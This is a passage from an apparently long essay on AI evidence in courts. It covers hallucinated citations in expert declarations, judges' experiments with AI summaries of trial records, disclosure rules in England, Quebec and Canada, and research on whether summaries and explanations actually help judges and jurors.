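Concord Music Group and other music publishers sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for copyright infringement. They wanted records of users' prompts and Claude's outputs relating to song lyrics, and the court had ordered Anthropic to produce a statistically significant sample. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, submitted a declaration on how large the sample should be. She proposed a relative margin of error of 25%, meaning that the estimate should be no more than a quarter above or below the true figure.

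The choice of margin of error greatly affects the sample size needed when the content being counted is rare. A standard approximation for the sample size is n ≈ z²(1 − p) / (ε²p), where p is the share of exchanges that contain the content, ε is the relative margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If one exchange in 16,000 reproduces lyrics, a researcher needs about 6.1 million exchanges for a 10% margin, about 980,000 for a 25% margin and about 250,000 for a 50% margin.

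Chen's declaration cited a journal article to support her margin. At a hearing on 13 May 2025, the publishers' lawyers said that no such article existed. Fortune (2025) reported that Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen rejected their request to question Chen but called the problem "a very serious and grave issue". Two days after the hearing, one of Anthropic's lawyers swore in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (Dukanovic, 2025) that a colleague had found a real article through Google and that she had asked Claude to format the link as a citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. Dukanovic's team checked the citation, opened the link and read the article, but missed the mistake, as well as wording errors in two other references. According to Dukanovic, Chen had read the real article before her declaration went to the court.

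In Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), the publishers objected that a lawyer was answering for Chen, and that they still did not know how much she had used Claude herself. They also noted that the real article gives a range of 10% to 50%, whereas Anthropic had called 25% "widely accepted". In the example above, that range runs from a quarter of a million exchanges to six million. Even a perfect citation would not have fixed this problem, and nobody could have found it without reading the article.

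Van Keulen struck the paragraph containing the citation. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI*, she called the error "a plain and simple AI hallucination", a term for something a language model has made up. She also said that it undermined the credibility of Chen's whole declaration, and she took this into account when she set the sample size. The publishers had asked for 25 million records and Anthropic for 1 million, and she ordered 5 million, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic's Olivia Chen's declaration* (2025). It is impossible to say how much the false citation affected that number. According to Dukanovic, the mistake that damaged Chen's credibility was made by her employer's lawyers.

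### One calculation, three answers

Owen Weber accused his aunt, the trustee of his inheritance, of keeping a house on Cat Island in the Bahamas that she should have sold. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the trust would have earned by selling it in 2004 and putting $250,000 into the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund. When he testified, it emerged that he had checked his calculations with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. Ranson could not remember what he had asked it, name its sources or explain how it arrived at an answer. He insisted that experts in his field generally accepted such tools, but could not name a publication to support this.

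In *Matter of Weber*, Judge Schopf (2024) describes asking Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 in that fund would have grown to between 31 December 2004 and 31 January 2021. Copilot gave $949,070.97 on the first computer, $948,209.63 on the second and a little more than $951,000 on the third. The first figure also differed from Ranson's. The three answers were only about 0.3% apart, and Schopf acknowledged that the differences were not large. But the fund had only one actual return over that period, so at least two of the answers were wrong or rested on different assumptions, for example about fees. In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, the law professor Eric Goldman wonders why anyone would use a chatbot for this when a calculator or a spreadsheet would do.

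Any court could repeat this test in a few minutes, though it can only expose errors. Three identical answers could all have been wrong.

Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable, and whether its calculations were good enough for court. It replied that experts should verify its work before anyone used it in court. Schopf concluded that Copilot's developers recognised the need for human supervision. That is a fair inference about the developers, but the reply says very little about Copilot's accuracy. Schopf would have had no good reason to believe Copilot if it had declared its calculations fit for court, and a chatbot's cautious answer is no more based on measurement than a confident one.

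None of this decided the case. Schopf had already rejected Ranson's damages figures because Ranson started counting more than three years before the trust owned the house and left out the $485,000 from its actual sale in 2022. He also found that Weber had not proved any breach of duty. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it, and that such evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing, which tests whether a method is generally accepted in its field. He contrasted Copilot with the DNA software in *People v. Wakefield*, which New York courts accepted after experts explained its formulas and pointed to peer-reviewed studies. Schopf sits on a county court, so judges elsewhere need not follow him.

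### "0% at fault"

In January 2020 an explosion at Watson Grinding, a factory in Houston, killed three people and damaged many homes. People affected sued 3M, which was responsible for maintaining the factory's gas detection system. 3M hired Josh Autenrieth of Knighthawk Engineering to write an independent report. According to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report*, he earned $90,000 for 30 pages. Before trial, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers noticed that a five-page document called a "citation overlay" looked AI-generated. Autenrieth's deposition, in which lawyers questioned him under oath, stopped for three hours while he collected his ChatGPT logs, which came to about 350 pages.

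ChatGPT wrote significant portions of the report by Autenrieth, 3M's expert witness, according to 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, which draws on court transcripts and case documents. Autenrieth had asked it for a report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault". He had also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?" 3M tried to disqualify him, and the plaintiffs then called him to the stand to explain how he had used AI. The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million.

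This verdict may not be due to the logs. Two similar decisions also found 3M partly responsible for the explosion, and this jury had other evidence about the gas detection system to consider. 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal all three decisions.

For anyone relying on an expert, the "0% at fault" prompt is more worrying than an invented reference. A careful reader can look up a reference, but a report written to support a chosen conclusion could mislead without containing anything false, because the chatbot could select facts to fit. A later section looks at how strongly this kind of framing affects people in experiments. Experts have always been tempted to please the side that pays them, and a chatbot makes that quicker to do, although it also keeps a record. In a case about AI evidence, an expert could just as easily ask a chatbot to show that an agent's logs contained no warning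 signs, and few jurors would know which log entries the answer left out.

### When courts let the expert testify

An expert who has already reached an opinion takes less risk by consulting a chatbot. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), the head of an axe came off and injured its owner. The owner's expert wrote in a report that the maker should have fixed the head to the handle with a pin. He then asked ChatGPT for the best way to attach a hammer head to its handle, and the answer agreed with him. *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* (Cooper, Harmon and Donato, 2025) explains that the judge in the Eastern District of New York let him testify, seeing "little risk" that ChatGPT had impaired the expert's judgment because he had based his report on decades of experience. ChatGPT's agreement adds little to his opinion, though, since he asked about a hammer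 rather than an axe, and the court might never have heard about an answer that contradicted him.

An expert in *In re Celsius Network* (2023), the bankruptcy of a cryptocurrency lender, had an AI system write a report on the value of the company's own token. According to the law firm Morvillo Abramowitz, the AI finished the report in 72 hours, while human authors would have needed more than 1,000. The report did not cite the facts or data behind its conclusions, and the expert had not reviewed the underlying material. The court excluded the report but let him testify because he knew enough about the subject himself. That compromise is harder to use when the evidence is agent logs too long for any person to read, since the expert may have no opinion apart from the AI's.

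Courts have disagreed over invented references. Dr. Sawyer, a toxicology expert in litigation over the blood-pressure drug valsartan, used an AI tool to look for scientific articles, and some of the sources he cited did not exist. The plaintiff's lawyers admitted to ten bad references, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Expert Report Admitted Despite AI Hallucinations in Citations*, but said that they were mostly in two pages of background. The defendants replied that Sawyer had taken wording directly from the fake sources. They also said he had testified that the articles were real and that he had read them, and had admitted the truth only after repeated questions.

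Thomas Vanaskie, a retired appeals judge serving as special master, declined to exclude Sawyer's opinions, finding that they otherwise came from reliable scientific methods. He said the false references might justify an award of costs, and the defendants could question Sawyer about them at trial. The defendants appealed to the trial judge, who considered the appeal moot because she had granted judgment in their favour.

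| Case | Did the opinion depend on AI output? | Had the expert checked the output? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kohls* | Not according to the expert, but the references did | No | Whole declaration excluded |
| *Concord* | No, a lawyer used AI to format references | The expert had read the real article, according to the lawyer | One paragraph struck, the rest less credible |
| *Weber* | Only as a check on the calculations | He could not explain it | Calculations rejected, mainly for other reasons |
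| *Ferlito* | No | It matched his finished report | Testimony allowed |
| Sawyer | The parties disagreed | No | Opinions allowed, with questions about the references |
| *Celsius* | Yes, AI wrote the report | No | Report excluded, expert allowed to testify |

Judges seem to care most about whether the expert's opinion would hold up without the AI. That explains *Ferlito* and *Celsius* well, but not why Hancock lost his whole declaration while Sawyer, with more bad references and a slower admission, kept his opinions. The difference may be that Provinzino was deciding for herself whom to believe, while Vanaskie was deciding what a jury could hear and left Sawyer's credibility to the jurors. Vanaskie's approach is sound only if the false sources did not supply the factual basis for Sawyer's opinions. The two sides disputed whether they did, and Rule 702 requires the judge to settle that question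 before the jury hears the expert.

These problems came to light because opponents noticed a reference they could not find or a document in a suspicious style, or because a witness admitted something under questioning. No opponent in these cases caught an AI tool giving a mistaken account of how a machine works. It seems more likely that opponents miss such mistakes than that the mistakes are rare.

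### Declaring AI use in England

English judges and professional bodies want experts to disclose their use of AI rather than leave an opponent to discover it. *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in January 2026 by The Academy of Experts, a professional body for expert witnesses, sorts uses of AI by risk. Experts must not hand their whole job to an AI tool, because that would breach their duty. Using AI to write an opinion, carry out analysis that the opinion depends on or reconstruct events is high-risk. The expert should tell the instructing lawyers beforehand, make sure nobody objects and keep the prompts. Checking grammar, organising documents and most research are low-risk. Experts may not need to mention these uses, but should be ready to explain them under cross-examination. Research can become high-risk if the expert does not know the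 subject. Asking ChatGPT to identify gas detection equipment would probably count as high-risk.

The Academy also expects experts to understand thoroughly how their AI tools work. A strict reading would rule out language models, which even their developers do not fully understand. On a more practical reading, an expert should know what a tool was built for, what information it uses and where it tends to fail, and Ranson would not have met even that standard.

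The Academy can only advise its members, but the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, has recommended formal requirements. Mosby (2026) notes in *Civil Justice Council Consultation on Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* that the Council's initial consultation included specific proposals for experts. The Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), exempted minor help such as transcription and spell-checking. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026), the final report, which followed in October, recommends that experts declare their use of AI in enough detail for the court and the other side to test the evidence.

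Lawyers would not have to make such a declaration about their written arguments, as long as a named lawyer took professional responsibility for them. This difference makes sense because, as Judge Tashima pointed out, judges can recognise bad legal work more easily than bad technical advice. With an expert, they need to know whose judgment they are relying on.

In November 2026, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who co-chaired the council's working group, advised expert witnesses to start disclosing their use of AI immediately rather than wait for new rules. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that she also encouraged them to discuss any planned use with the lawyers who hire them. She saw the main risk as "the erosion of independent judgment". Experts who kept quiet could face searching questions in court. The article also describes *Cornwall Council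 v M* (2026), in which a social worker used Copilot to produce assessments of parenting and of relatives who might care for a child. The judge in that case found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and could not give the assessments much weight.

Pressure to use AI can also come from lawyers. The Law Gazette reports that a solicitor insisted on giving an expert a draft report written by AI. Mr Justice Waksman, another High Court judge, called this "a gross breach of duty". In a survey of expert witnesses, 14% said they would accept work on those terms.

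Some practitioners think a broad duty to disclose goes too far. Lawyers complain in Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* that routine preparation and research might count as AI "influencing" a witness's evidence. AICPA & CIMA's *Expert witness used Copilot to cross-check calculations, irking judge* (2025), written for accountants, argues that an expert who finds a source through AI and verifies it need only cite the source, since nobody discloses the use of a search engine or a spreadsheet. That would be reasonable if experts always verified their sources, but Hancock and Sawyer did not, and in both cases the other side discovered this.

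A vague declaration could also conceal important details about how an expert used AI. Smith expects experts to describe their method and confirm that AI was appropriate for the purpose, but to name the tool only in exceptional cases. Disputes about AI evidence should be among the exceptions, because the tool may come from one of the parties. The prompts matter even more than the tool's name. Autenrieth could have truthfully declared that he used ChatGPT to help draft his report without revealing that he had asked it to clear 3M of all blame. AICPA & CIMA's stricter advice is that an expert who relies substantially on an AI answer should give the platform, the prompt and the date.

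Somebody still has to read what the expert discloses. The Watson Grinding plaintiffs had lawyers who could go through 350 pages of logs and pick out the damaging prompts. A defendant without a lawyer or an expert might receive the same pages and ask another chatbot to summarise them.

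## What is lost when AI summarises evidence for a judge?

A long trial without a jury can leave a judge to find the facts alone from thousands of pages of testimony. Like a litigant with 350 pages of chatbot logs, the judge may be tempted to have AI summarise the record. AI can do this in seconds, but it can also drop the qualifications an expert attached to an opinion, make it unclear who said what, or leave out a passage that would have changed the judge's mind. The parties can challenge an expert's report in court, but they may never see a summary that a judge reads in private.

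### A judge tests AI on his own trial

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, heard *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, a challenge to about two dozen provisions of a 2021 Texas election law, without a jury. The trial involved about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. An experienced lawyer or paralegal reportedly needs an hour to summarise 25 pages of testimony, so the transcript alone would take about 200 hours. In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez (2025) describes how he tried to reduce that work with Merlin, a commercial platform for searching legal documents.

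Rodriguez uploaded about a thousand documents, including the testimony, the exhibits and both sides' briefs. When a user asks a question, Merlin searches the documents for relevant passages, and a language model then writes an answer from them. This makes the model less likely to invent facts, but the answer will leave out any evidence the search misses.

Rodriguez asked Merlin to explain how curbside voting works in Texas, and asked an intern to explain it from one witness's testimony on a single day. Merlin produced an answer within seconds, drawing on several witnesses and linking its statements to the transcript. He found this answer a useful starting point for locating evidence, but thought the intern's version was more focused and would have been more useful in a draft opinion.

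He prints both answers in full, and they also differ in what they leave out. The intern reported that voters often wait for an election worker and that the process may take more than 45 minutes. Merlin's answer was longer but mentioned neither fact. It described the security of curbside voting as "considered to be on par with" voting indoors, and only in the citation did it attribute this to the deposition of one witness, Scarpello. It also stated that every polling place in Texas offers curbside voting and that all election workers in Harris County receive training in it. Merlin cited the same page of the transcript for both claims, so a judge would have to open that page to see whether the witness was speaking about the whole state or only the county.

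The comparison is not entirely fair, because the intern had a narrower task. Still, a judge deciding whether voting rules burden people might want a detail like a 45-minute wait.

Rodriguez then tested Merlin's drafting by asking it for findings of fact and conclusions of law on whether a restriction on paid canvassing in the presence of mail-in ballots violated free speech. He had already published his own decision on the restriction but did not upload it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model Merlin used at the time, produced 1,685 summaries of the uploaded material and then wrote a 12-page answer based on them, so the answer could not include anything the summaries had omitted.

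Only two or three of the 12 pages were relevant. The rest discussed other parts of the law and parties who were not challenging the restriction, including some who had already left the case. The answer applied the same legal standard as Rodriguez had, but he suspected it did so only because the plaintiffs, who favoured that standard, had filed more briefs.

His second prompt asked only for facts and gave detailed instructions. This time Merlin produced ten pages that he called impressive, with specific and accurate examples. These included a group that had cancelled candidate forums and a state official who could not say how close a canvasser and a voter must be for their interaction to count as "in-person".

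The second prompt asked for conclusions "showing how Section 7.04 has limited" the plaintiffs' speech, and for examples of witnesses' confusion about the law. As published, it does not ask for evidence that the restriction had little effect. Rodriguez had sat through the trial and reached his own findings, and he acknowledges that he had to build some judgments about the facts into the prompt. A judge who used the same prompt before deciding would get a well-referenced argument for one side. The expert in the Watson Grinding trial asked ChatGPT to show that his client was "0% at fault", and a judge could unintentionally slant an answer in much the same way.

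Rodriguez warns that a judge may become "anchored" to an AI's answer, or accept it because it matches what the judge already believes. Although he does not use generative AI to draft the orders he files, he thinks much of the alarm is misplaced, because a lazy judge can already copy from the winning side's brief, and AI can help judges catch lawyers who misdescribe the record. This defence is reasonable, since judges have always relied on other people's summaries. But when a lawyer's brief misstates the evidence, the other side can read it and reply.

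### AI in judges' chambers

Some courts have gone beyond one judge's experiment. The Michigan Supreme Court has adopted Learned Hand, an AI platform designed for judges and their staff. In Canada, the Superior Court of Québec gave 22 volunteer judges access to nine AI tools between December 2025 and March 2026. According to the court's *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), several of its judges had already been using ChatGPT and other consumer products on their own.

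The court configured its tools to refuse requests to summarise long texts, interpret legal texts or help with a decision, but six of the 19 judges who completed the final survey reported using them to summarise texts or documents. Those texts may have been short, though the project team acknowledged that such restrictions would not stop a determined user. Fourteen judges considered the tools reliable enough for preparatory work, while four said the tools had sometimes sent them in a wrong or misleading direction. The survey covered what judges did and thought, so it cannot show whether an AI answer changed a ruling.

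In the United States, AI errors have reached published rulings. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious mistakes. Both later told Senator Chuck Grassley that their staff had used AI. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT. A law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to pull together information from the case file. Wingate's order had relied on statements from four people whose declarations were not in the record.

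The lawyers could catch these errors because the orders were public. If the same fabrications had appeared only in a memo the judge read before a hearing, nobody outside chambers could have corrected them. In both cases a member of staff had used the tool, yet few courts seem to have rules for staff. In Canadian Lawyer's 2026 survey, *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, only three courts said they had rules on how law clerks may use generative AI.

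Private arbitrators, who decide disputes in place of a court, face the same risk. In April 2026 a Quebec judge set aside an arbitrator's award because it relied on legal sources that did not exist. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) notes that those sources were central to the arbitrator's reasoning.

### What official guidance allows

In England and Wales, the judiciary's guidance lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task for AI, and tells judges to take care that the summary is accurate. Quebec's courts are more restrictive. In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec decision cited non-existent cases, which raised the possibility that the judge had used AI. The province's courts adopted joint guidelines that September.

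CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that Quebec judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate their own text, to do some administrative work, and to find information in specified sources. They may not use it to analyse facts, assess evidence or credibility, or interpret "the relevance of facts". They should not give the AI notes about ongoing cases or legally protected information. The courts' press release, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), calls these rules recommendations. The lawyer Dmitry Shniger complains in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) that the rules list prohibitions without explaining how to use the technology properly.

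The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, issued its first AI guidelines in 2024, mainly to raise awareness of risks. But according to Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, the edition released on 20 October 2026 encourages judges to use AI in ways that fit judicial principles, and an appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. In *Summarize This?* (2026), a column on Canadian guidance published a week later, University of Ottawa law professor Amy Salyzyn credited the council with thoughtful engagement.

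Summaries are hard to classify under any system that sorts uses of AI into permitted and forbidden ones. Suppose a judge asks an AI tool to find every mention of a false match rate in an expert's report. Under Quebec's guidelines, that looks like locating information within a specified source. If the judge asks for a one-page summary instead, the request may still feel like clerical work, but the tool has to choose which facts are important enough to keep. That choice comes close to interpreting their relevance, which the guidelines reserve for the judge.

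Under the Canadian council's approach, Mach explains, individual judges will not usually have to disclose their use of AI, just as they don't disclose the help of a law clerk or a spell-checker. Courts as institutions must instead be open about which tools they use, how they evaluated them and what safeguards apply. A defendant may therefore know that the court has a summarising tool, but not whether the judge used it on the defence expert's report. Judge Tashima's objection to treating a technical advisor like a law clerk also applies to AI summaries, because few judges would notice that a summary had misdescribed the tests of a face-recognition system.

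### How a summary can go wrong

The following short report is invented. Its author is a prosecution expert in a face-recognition case like the one in the first section:

> I tested version 4 of the software on 2,000 well-lit photographs. Its false match rate was about 1 in 10,000. The image in this case was taken at night. I expect more errors on such images, perhaps several times as many, but I have not tested any. The police searched one million photographs, and I do not know whether the culprit's was among them. The defendant's ranked first. In my opinion, the score reflects the shape of his face, but the defence's expert believes it reflects his beard.

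A bad summary of it, also invented, might read:

> The software has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, but the rate is several times higher for camera images taken at night. Follow-up tests confirmed the match. The defendant ranked first because of the shape of his face and his beard.

The summary is fluent, and most of its words have some basis in the report. It nevertheless contains five different kinds of error.

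**Invention.** This is the easiest error to catch, because a judge who checks the report will find no follow-up tests in it. Restricting an AI tool to approved documents does not completely prevent invention. The Superior Court of Québec blocked its citation tool from searching the web or using the underlying model's general knowledge, but the tool still made up an author's first name in one of ten test questions. The software platform's automatically collected data showed high user satisfaction with the tool, and the project team suggested that users might not notice occasional errors.

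The summary leaves out the size of the search and the possibility that the culprit's photograph might not have been among those searched. These are arguably the most important facts in the report, because at the error rate found in testing, a search of a million photographs would produce about 100 matches to innocent people. A judge could check every sentence of the summary against the report and still miss omissions like these, so the only sure way to find them is to read the report itself.

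Quebec's pilot gives a rough measure of how accuracy and completeness can diverge. One of its tools reproduced sections of an internal guide to family law. It quoted the guide word for word in all ten test answers, but the evaluators rated only 40% of them complete. The 40% figure is not an error rate for case summaries, because the tool retrieved passages rather than summarising evidence, and the court's team wrote the questions and graded the answers itself.

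**Overgeneralisation.** The expert measured a false match rate for one version of the software on well-lit photographs, but the summary presents it as the rate for the software in general. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for this kind of change in 4,900 summaries that ten language models wrote of scientific texts, such as turning "the treatment was effective in this group of patients" into "the treatment is effective". Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the AI summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation as summaries by human experts. Most models overgeneralised even when explicitly asked for accuracy.

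The models in that study are now old, and current ones may have different error rates. The study also used scientific articles rather than court documents. But an expert's report on an AI system has a similar structure. It gives a result that holds only for the conditions of a test, and the parties in court often dispute whether those conditions match the case.

**Lost uncertainty.** The expert's "perhaps several times as many" was a guess about night-time images, which the expert had never tested, but the summary presents it as a finding. This makes the software sound less accurate at night, but it also makes the evidence sound better tested, which a judge could easily miss. The second effect matters most in gatekeeping, because Rule 702 requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient data, and a judge who had read only the summary would think the expert had data on night-time images.

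The two experts disagree about what produced the score, but the summary joins their explanations with "and", so a dispute the factfinder has to resolve looks like an agreed account. Merlin's description of curbside voting as "considered" secure had a similar effect, because it made one witness's opinion seem generally accepted.

An AI summary may also give one side more space because that side wrote more. Rodriguez's suspicion about the plaintiffs' briefs was only a guess, but the possibility matters in lawsuits against AI companies, which can afford to file many documents. A judge who asked for a summary of the whole record might get mostly the company's view of its own system.

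Human clerks make all of these mistakes too, but a judge can ask a clerk why they left out a passage, and a clerk who has read the report may remember the reason. An AI tool asked the same question may give a plausible explanation that does not describe how it wrote the summary.

### Do summaries help the reader?

Even an accurate summary may not help much. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 law students to find text in a legal complaint, the document that begins a lawsuit, and to judge the complaint's quality. Each student had a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the text, both, or neither.

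| Help from AI | Time taken | Quality of work |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting only | 30% less than with no help | No reduction |
| Summary only | No change | No change |
| Highlighting and summary | Less than with no help, but more than with highlighting alone | No change |

Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters Labs, part of a company that sells legal software, and a commercial partner supplied the AI model. The summaries were only one sentence long, so the experiment does not show that a detailed summary would be useless to a judge. The students were also not deciding a case. It is still plausible that highlighting would serve a court better than a summary, because it leaves the original words in front of the reader. If the AI fails to highlight the sentence about untested night-time images, a hurried judge might skip it, but it is still on the page, whereas a summary could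 leave it out entirely.

Highlighting can also make summaries faster to check. Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which two legally trained employees reviewed AI summaries of complaints. When highlighting showed which words had most influenced the AI model, the average review time fell from 148 to 83 seconds per document. Highlighting any words that also appeared in the summary did not save time. The employees said the first kind of highlighting made them trust the summaries more. That is a benefit only if the summaries deserved more trust, and a study with two reviewers is too small to establish that.

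AI summaries seem to be more helpful to people who would otherwise struggle with the original. *Translating Legalese* (Ash, Kesari and colleagues, 2024) tested simplified AI summaries of judicial opinions in a survey experiment. The summaries helped people understand the main features of a ruling, and people with less formal education were especially likely to rate them highly. This is good news for public understanding of the courts, but it applies less well to evidence. A judge who writes an opinion has already decided which facts matter and who won, while an AI summarising evidence before a decision has to select facts when those questions are still open.

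The closest evidence on judges' actual decisions comes from studies of risk scores, which condense facts about a defendant into a prediction, such as whether the person will return to court. Nielsen and colleagues review several of these studies. In preliminary results from a randomised experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, giving judges the scores had little effect on their decisions. In a similar experiment in Polk County, Iowa, some decisions shifted towards more lenient conditions and others towards harsher ones. A study in Virginia found that judges departed from the scores by showing more leniency to young defendants and less to Black defendants.

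A prose summary is harder for judges to resist than a risk score, even though these results might suggest that they are good at resisting what an algorithm tells them. A judge who distrusts a score can set it aside and look at the defendant's record, but one who has read only a summary of the record may have no other knowledge of the case to check it against. The Virginia study also shows that testing the AI tool alone would be insufficient, since the tool's effect depends on how judges respond.

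### The cost of checking 7,600 documents

An Australian case shows how quickly the time saved by AI summaries can disappear when somebody has to verify them. *Jahani v Qiu* (2026) arose from the collapse of a property group that had more than 30 developments and allegedly owed purchasers over A$288 million in deposits. The companies bringing the claim wanted to prove the contents of about 7,600 documents through summaries. Section 50 of Australia's Evidence Act provides for this when there are too many documents to examine conveniently. (US courts have a comparable rule, which a later section discusses.)

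The plaintiffs used generative AI to extract information from the documents, and their solicitors reviewed and corrected the results by hand. Carolino (2026), in *Federal Court rules on cost impacts of AI use*, reports that the plaintiffs served the summaries on 11 August and an updated version, with the underlying documents, three days later. The defendants made spot checks and found errors. The plaintiffs acknowledged the errors but disputed whether they mattered.

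The final hearing was due to begin on 28 September. The defendants argued that they could not check the summaries properly while preparing for it, and the court moved the hearing to 1 February 2027. It ordered the plaintiffs to pay the costs the defendants had wasted because of the change.

Justice Cheeseman attributed the delay largely to the way the plaintiffs had run the exercise, particularly their late disclosure of how much it had grown, and not to AI itself. The defendants had also relied on the Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)*, which warns of cost penalties for presenting inaccurate AI material. She held that the note gave no separate reason to penalise the plaintiffs, because its purpose was not to discourage responsible use. Another judge of the same court had recently encouraged the parties in a class action against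 McDonald's to use AI on what *Judge puts AI 'lodestar' to test in complex class action* (Neilson, 2026) calls an "enormous body" of material.

Cheeseman also suggested that the defendants could use AI to speed up their own review, as long as they verified its work against the documents. That would make the contest more equal, but if both sides used the same model, they might both repeat its mistakes.

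The defendants had 45 days between receiving the documents and the planned hearing. If a lawyer needed five minutes to compare each summary with its source, checking all 7,627 documents would take about 636 hours, or 16 weeks of full-time work. Using AI could reduce the plaintiffs' workload, but unless they checked the results thoroughly, much of the work would pass to the defendants. This would be especially hard on a defendant with few resources.

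Checking a random sample takes much less time. If a share p of the summaries contains errors, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is roughly 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 1% of the summaries are wrong, a sample of 300 would include an error about 95% of the time, and checking it would take 25 hours at the same speed. Finding no errors in that sample would be good evidence that no more than about 1% of the summaries were wrong. But 1% of 7,627 is still about 76 documents, and the sample would not show which ones. That may be acceptable when the summaries support a total, such as the amount paid in deposits, because small errors are unlikely to change the result much. Sampling is a poor way to check an AI agent's activity logs when the case depends on whether a single warning appeared in them.

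The saving also depends on what the judge does with the summary. Rodriguez used Merlin's answers to find passages in 5,000 pages of testimony that he had already heard, so even an incomplete answer could save him hours of searching. A judge who asks for a summary of one expert's 30-page report has much less to gain, because the report might take an hour to read and there is no quicker way to find out what the summary left out. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) is part of the research into better ways to check summaries, and a later section looks at such tools. Until they can reliably detect omissions, a judge who needs to know the limits of an expert's tests will have to read the report.

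## Do explanations make people understand AI evidence, or only feel that they do?

An explanation is supposed to keep judges and jurors from misunderstanding an expert's report on an AI system. People often say that an explanation helped them, but this is weak evidence that they understood. They can feel that they understand a machine without being able to answer questions about it, and they can find an explanation useful even when the AI's answer is wrong. In court, this false sense of understanding may be more harmful than confusion, because a juror who feels sure has less reason to listen carefully to the other side's expert than a confused juror, who probably will.

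### Three ways to measure an explanation

Researchers can measure felt understanding by asking people how well they understand a system, and tested understanding by asking questions that only someone who understood the system could answer. They can measure reliance by observing whether people accept the system's output. They need to measure reliance separately for correct and incorrect outputs, because a person who accepts everything will score perfectly on the correct ones.

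Take the tuberculosis tool from the first section, which raised some patients' scores because of the type of X-ray machine. Suppose an AI explainer tells a group of mock jurors that the tool flags patients with "shadows typical of tuberculosis". A researcher asks how well they understand the tool, then asks whether a different machine could have changed a score, and finally shows them several flagged patients, only some of whom have the disease. The following results are invented:

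| Measurement | No explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding, out of 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Jurors who answer the question about the machine correctly | 40% | 25% |
| Correct flags accepted | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong flags accepted | 35% | 50% |

A researcher who only asked the jurors how they felt would call this explanation a success, and so might one who only counted correct decisions. If a share q of the flags is right, the explanation changes the share of correct decisions by 10q − 15(1 − q) percentage points, which is positive when q is above 0.6. With a tool that is right nine times out of ten, the share of correct decisions rises by 7.5 percentage points, even though the jurors have become worse at recognising the tool's mistakes.

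A hospital might accept that trade, but a court usually shouldn't, because people sue over an output, or contest it at trial, when they have some reason to think it was wrong. The last row of the table therefore matters more than the average.

A faithful explanation could also fail these tests. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), treats usefulness as separate from faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is useful if it helps people achieve their goal, such as making a more accurate decision. A complete and correct description of a neural network's calculations would be faithful, but few jurors could use it.

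People can underestimate how well they understand an AI system as well as overestimate it. *Better Together?* (2024) describes novices who considered an AI system alone and in groups. Most rated their understanding the same before and after seeing explanations, but said in conversation that it had improved. The explanations had shown them how much more there was to know, so they judged themselves by a stricter standard. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of experiments with users, similarly reports that explanations revealing a model's inner workings improved people's answers to test questions without making them feel that they understood more. A juror who feels somewhat confused may therefore have understood more than one who found everything clear.

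### The illusion of explanatory depth

People overestimated their understanding of machines long before AI. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower than their first ones.

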